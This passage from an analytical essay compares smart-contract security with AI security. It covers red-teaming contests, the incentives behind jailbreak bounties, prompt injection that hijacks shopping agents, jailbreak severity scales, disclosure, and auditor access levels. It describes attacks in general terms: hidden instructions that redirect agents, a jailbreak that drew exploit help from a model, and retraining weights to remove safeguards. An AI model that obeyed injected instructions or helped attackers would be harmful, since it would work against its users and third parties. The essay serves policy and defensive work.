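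Public contests reach more people. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for the leading developers, relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants try to make an agent act against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent will read during a task. They work in simulated environments, so no real accounts are at risk.

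The platform's community has about 15,000 members, and the best performer in its original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can and will do this work now that attacks on agents require more technical skill. Contract contests have the same shortage of experts, but a newcomer to them can read a contract's full source code, while most people who test a hosted model see only its behavior.

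### Harm without a market price

In the finder's inequality, V is the money a finder can take, which is close to nothing for most jailbreaks. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a poison makes no money from the model, and the harm falls on whoever the poison reaches. A finder who cares only about money and has no buyer gains more from even a small bounty than from using the jailbreak. But $25,000 may not dissuade someone who wants to poison another person.

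Rewards for jailbreaks therefore do little to compete with crime. They mainly pay honest people for their time, and the developer chooses the amount. samczsun's distinction between a project's treasury and its users' deposits also applies here. A developer pays rewards from its own budget, while the possible harm to other people may be far larger and never appear in its accounts.

No one has a figure that shows how serious a jailbreak is, as a pool's balance does for a contract flaw. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 worldwide. According to CNAS, Anthropic called the problem potentially narrow and said it had only verbal evidence, while officials stressed the credibility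 of the partner that reported it. The government lifted the controls after 19 days. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic maintains the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set the model apart.

Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
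- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can learn of it

The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero. The value of a contract flaw also changes, but anyone can look up the contract's new balance.

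If a developer based rewards on the total score, posting a jailbreak online would increase its reward. The last score measures how easily attackers can learn of a jailbreak, so one that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero and a public one gets full marks. A reward scheme would have to leave that score out, even though it matters when deciding how urgently to respond.

CNAS proposes a different set of measures, including whether a jailbreak still works over long conversations and tasks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this system to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A common scale would help developers and governments discuss the same jailbreak, but it wouldn't give the jailbreak's value in dollars.

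Jailbreaks also call for more secrecy than contract flaws. Once a project has repaired a contract, it can publish the flaw so that others learn from it. A jailbreak may remain dangerous after a repair, because a variant may still work or the same technique may defeat other companies' models. Developers therefore have good reason to require non-disclosure agreements, but these also prevent outsiders from checking whether a developer fixed the problem or paid fairly. Repairs can also block legitimate use. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

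### Agents with money and stolen weights

An attacker's incentives are much closer to those for smart contracts when an AI agent can spend its user's money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 shopping agents read a web page with hidden instructions, the instructions work 60 per cent of the time, and each hijacked agent sends the attacker $100, for a total of $600,000. With q at 0.3 and L at $50,000, the attack is worth $130,000 on average, far more than OpenAI's $7,500 safety reward. Banks can reverse many payments, which lowers q, but cryptocurrency payments lack that protection.

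Such an attack also gives a bounty programme something definite to pay for, because the finder can demonstrate it in a test account and the developer can calculate how much money would have been lost. The developer could then set rewards as a share of the possible loss, as smart-contract projects do. Limiting how much an agent may spend would reduce both the loss and the bounty needed to compete with theft.

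Stolen weights are valuable too, since a thief could sell them to a competitor or a government. They have no public price, and a seller might struggle to find a buyer without being caught, but a government that steals weights for its own use doesn't need a buyer. The developer bears much of the loss from a theft, so it has a stronger reason to pay well for reports of flaws that expose weights than for jailbreaks. Google's programme explicitly covers attacks that extract a model's complete confidential parameters, though its $20,000 maximum for AI flaws is far less than a leading model costs to train.

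A flaw that exposes the weights will often be in ordinary software, where a finder can prove it and an engineer can fix it. But bounty hunters can't test every route to the weights. Anthropic's rules forbid them to deceive its staff and exclude attacks that involve an insider. Those limits are sensible, but they rule out testing the method that attackers used against Drift's signers.

### Reporting flaws and legal protection

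People who find a flaw also need to know that reporting it won't get them sued. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules of its security bounty, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith. The programme excludes jailbreaks, so it is less clear how far the promise protects someone who reports one.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and the technical one protects them from losing their accounts. Testing a model's safeguards can look just like misuse, so a developer may ban someone without realising they are a researcher. To keep developers from favouring friendly researchers, the paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities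 could help decide who gets protected access, or developers could offer a fair appeal.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can reproduce and sort reports more easily, and disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws. It also proposes a shared way to pass reports to everyone a flaw may affect. If one jailbreak works on five companies' models, a private report to one of them leaves the other four exposed. Anthropic's security policy lets researchers report similar flaws to other organisations, but each researcher still has to work out whom to tell.

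CNAS proposes giving that job to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on other companies' models and decide what to publish. This would suit the most dangerous findings, which a researcher can't safely send to a long list of strangers. A government office may be less suitable for everyday flaws, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, and researchers outside the United States may not want to report to an intelligence agency. A broader disclosure system could handle those cases and pass only dangerous findings to the government.

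## Auditor access, payment and accountability

Outsiders can check a smart-contract auditor's work because the deployed code is public and the report usually is too. AI assessors need the developer's permission to look beyond its public products, so readers of their reports have to trust both the developer's choice of what to show and the assessors' judgement.

### How outsiders check a contract and its auditors

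Because the blockchain stores only a contract's bytecode, many projects publish the source code. Anyone can check that the two match by compiling the source with the same compiler version and settings, then comparing the result with the bytecode at the contract's address. Blockchain explorers, which are websites for looking up contracts and transactions, do this automatically and label matching source "verified". The label doesn't mean that the contract has been formally verified or audited.

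An audit report names the commit it covers, so rival firms can read the same code and look for what the auditors missed. After the Balancer theft, anyone could compare the auditors' explanations with their earlier reports and with the dates on which the code changed. The transactions used in a theft are also public. Auditors who miss a flaw therefore have little chance of hiding the mistake, though they may lose market share for only a few months.

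### Contracts with unpublished source

Some projects keep their source code private to avoid helping attackers. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* cites figures from Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, showing that attackers took $36.7 million over six months from four contracts with unpublished source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* reports five affected protocols. The largest loss, $26.2 million, was at the crypto platform Truebit on 8 January 2026.

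Keeping the source private did not hide the code from anyone determined to read it. The attackers used decompilers, which turn bytecode back into something closer to source code, though without the programmer's comments. An AI model can then search the result for flaws. Defenders can do the same. Cantina's *the truebit exploit explained* describes how the security firm's analysts used Truebit's bytecode to find out how the attack worked.

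Keeping a contract's source code unpublished discourages honest reviewers, and many bounty programmes exclude such contracts. Suppose honest searchers and thieves would find a flaw at equal rates if the source were public, and that withholding it cuts the thieves' rate by half and the honest searchers' rate by nine-tenths. The chance that an honest searcher finds the flaw first then falls from one half to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or one in six. The closed-source contract is still safer in its first weeks because thieves find flaws more slowly, but it is more likely to lose its money over its lifetime.

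Four exploits cannot show whether these invented rates are realistic. Chainalysis puts all thefts over the same six months at more than $1 billion, so the four account for less than 4 per cent of the money stolen. That share would suggest that contracts with unpublished source were unusually dangerous if they held 1 per cent of the money at risk, but unusually safe if they held 10 per cent. The Truebit theft also makes up 71 per cent of the $36.7 million taken in the four exploits, so the total depends largely on one incident.

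Age is another possible explanation. Truebit's flaw was an integer overflow, like the one in the BeautyChain theft. DL News says programmers and auditors now check new contracts rigorously for this mistake. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI to scan obsolete contracts in bulk, which would put old code at risk whether or not its source was public. A fair test would compare contracts with and without published source that are similar in age and value.

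### What a developer lets an assessor see

The case for secrecy is stronger for hosted AI models than for smart contracts. The models' weights are not on a public ledger, so an attacker who has not stolen them can only send prompts and study the answers. But honest outsiders have the same limited access unless the developer grants them more.

Suppose a developer states that its model can't help design a pathogen. Assessors who see only outputs can ask the model for help, but if it fails, they may not know whether it lacks the ability, a filter blocked the answer or they wrote poor prompts. With the weights, they can retrain the model to stop refusing and then test what it can do. They would need access to the organisation to learn whether the developer's own tests gave a more worrying result, or whether staff use a more capable version that customers never see.

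Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes do not disclose who carried out an outside assessment. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, and the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed a standard, AEF-1, for what such agreements should contain. Assessments that meet the standard disclose the assessor's identity, the scope, and any limits on access and publication. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

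Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to answer them, making later results meaningless. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Smart-contract auditors can publish their tests because a contract cannot be trained on them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

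Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which specify how much auditors have verified and how much they have taken on trust. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them |
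| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights, training data, systems and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
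| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites, with inspections at short notice by independent teams | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the system's designers |

In a level 1 audit, the auditors might test a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. They could still miss an ability that only skilled prompting reveals, or a more dangerous system that the company never mentioned.

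At level 2, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests, which can expose selective reporting. They also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Customers can't compute a hash of a hosted model's weights, but auditors can compare statistical signatures, which are patterns in the models' outputs. For example, if the audited model begins its answer to a certain prompt with "Yes" 30 per cent of the time, and the public product does so 45 per cent of the time over 1,000 attempts, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, so something about the system almost certainly differs. Matching signatures are weaker evidence than a matching hash, because two versions can behave alike on every prompt tested and differently on others.

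Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, largely because auditors can't be sure they have seen everything. Disabling a safety feature is a small change, and someone could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To detect secret training, auditors would need to account for the company's computing power. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but its records account for only 70 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the missing 2 million chip-hours allow about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is about 3 per cent of the 10<sup>26</sup> that several American laws use to define a frontier model, which is too little to train such a model from scratch but enough to retrain an existing one to drop its restrictions.

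Even complete records would be useless if the company could falsify them, so level 3 would require cryptographic evidence of where the records came from. Level 4 auditors would also take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues want level 4 for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side may expect the other to cheat. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain.

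### Whether open weights are like open code

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can audit it without the developer's permission. They can record its hash, test it as often as they can afford, examine its activations as it runs, and retrain it to see what a criminal could make it do. A rival auditor can then repeat the tests on the same weights. Developers of hosted models can prevent this kind of check.

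Open weights are still closer to a contract's bytecode than to its source. They specify exactly what the computer will calculate but not what each part is for, and no decompiler can recover that information for a large language model. The nearest equivalent to source code is the training data and the programs that processed it. An auditor can check a contract's source by recompiling it, which takes seconds and gives identical bytecode. Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars and may not reproduce the same weights, so few auditors could use it to confirm that the developer had disclosed the right data.

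Auditors who can download a model's weights would still find the data useful. Kaneko's method for recovering a trigger planted through training labels, for example, requires labelled examples as well as weights. Downloading the model also won't show whether the developer ignored a warning or used a more dangerous version internally. Brundage and colleagues limit most of their proposal to closed models, because open-weight models need different safeguards and don't always present auditors with the same access problems.

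### Who pays the auditor

Smart-contract projects normally choose and pay their own auditors, and AI developers often do the same for outside assessments. Even when payment doesn't depend on the result, auditors have a conflict of interest, because one who gives a harsh verdict may not be hired again. Smart-contract auditors have thousands of possible clients and can survive losing one, but there are so few leading AI developers that an assessor who loses one as a client may lose much of its income and its access to the most advanced models.

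In other industries, an auditor's independence may come into question if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 per cent limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor specialising in frontier AI might struggle to meet either limit. It could take on other work, but consulting for the same developers would create a new conflict of interest. Many people qualified to do the audits also own shares in AI companies. Their proposal would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs.

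Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but the auditor still needs the client's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues therefore called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. An insurer could do so, since if it has to pay when a system causes harm, it benefits from learning about problems before it sells the policy. But it has this incentive only for losses the policy covers, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide which exclusions to allow, and expect insurance to work better for ordinary operating risks than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing new models.

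Accreditation would show that auditors have the necessary skills, and fields such as biosecurity would have separate endorsements. The proposal also includes an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether both reach the same conclusion. Rival auditors can recheck a smart-contract audit without an overseer because the code is public, so an overseer matters more for closed AI systems.

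Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company, so wider auditing could bring their employers more business. Their recommendations on independence would also restrict those employers.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

A million-dollar audit is a small expense for the largest developers but could strain a new company's budget. If audits are voluntary, careful developers pay for them and release later than careless ones. Expert time is also limited. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers for some of the work, since many already have the technical skills.

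Developers also have reason to fear that an auditor will leak their secrets or take ideas to a competitor. They can require auditors to work on company premises, or show certain documents to only some of the audit team. Researchers have tried secure computing environments in which neither the auditor nor the developer can see the other's confidential material. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute took part in one trial, but it covered only small systems not in commercial use.

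Bans on copying documents and taking notes make it harder for anyone else to check the auditors, because a second team can't review the same evidence without going back to the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their methods in enough detail for someone with equal access to repeat the work. Smart-contract auditors face fewer such restrictions, because anyone can retrieve the deployed code years later.

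Fixed standards can turn audits into a formality. If a standard rewards a high refusal rate on 500 known questions, a developer can train a model to refuse those questions while it remains vulnerable to others. Standards bodies often take years to revise their rules, while AI abilities can change within months. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting auditors choose and update the methods. But developers could then look for an auditor whose methods suit them, and an overseer would have to judge whether an unusual method was better or merely easier to pass.

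### What an auditor owes when wrong

Smart-contract auditors usually limit what they promise, as Spearbit did with its disclaimer on BEX. Sherlock took on more risk by insuring Euler as well as reviewing its upgrade, but the $4.5 million claim it agreed to pay covered only about 2.3 per cent of the money stolen.

The theft also affected people who had no agreement with Sherlock. Rekt lists more than $17 million of collateral belonging to Angle, which issues a token tied to the euro, and $11.9 million at Balancer. If the attacker had not returned the recoverable money, $4.5 million would have covered little of the damage.

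Making an auditor pay for missing a serious flaw can improve its incentives, even if the payment is small. Suppose an auditor must pay $5 million if thieves exploit a serious flaw it missed, and it puts the chance of this at 2 per cent. Its expected loss is $100,000, so it gains by spending up to that amount on extra checks that would remove the risk. If the payment is fixed, the auditor also knows the most it can lose.

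Unlimited liability could drive auditors away from the systems that most need them. A single AI disaster might cause more than $1 billion in damage, perhaps a thousand times the fee for a level 2 audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. Copying Sherlock's arrangement would also require a payment trigger as clear as a theft from a pool. If someone uses a chatbot while planning an attack, a court might first have to decide whether the answers made any difference and whether a competent auditor would have foreseen them.

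### What the law requires in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does not require audits. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), their report on each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that none were. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

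According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, required an annual independent audit and prohibited the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed both provisions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps a duty, much like California's, to report the involvement of outside evaluators, and takes effect in January 2027.

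The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. DLA Piper (2026) described it at the time as the only American AI law with such a requirement.

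The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but can make them work on site and restrict their note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer redact their version too.

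These annual audits do not provide assurance before deployment, because they may come months after a model's release. They mainly check whether the developer followed the act and its own framework, so a company could pass by setting a lenient risk threshold and respecting it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the act's obligations, but the act limits it to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself. The duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section. The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, although Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted, detailed criteria for frontier AI.

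Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine might therefore cost no more than a level 2 audit, though a developer that skipped the audit would also risk its reputation and further fines.

Congress may change these rules. The White House has urged it to override state AI laws. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar system. If a federal law required equivalent audits, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

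The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to an assessment before release, but signing it is voluntary. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories commit to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own. They may rely on internal tests alone if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

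None of these AI rules requires anyone to audit a smart contract. The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, set requirements for smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements, but it let the seller assess its own compliance. DeFi projects have bought audits mostly because users and investors expect them, so a project can launch without one.
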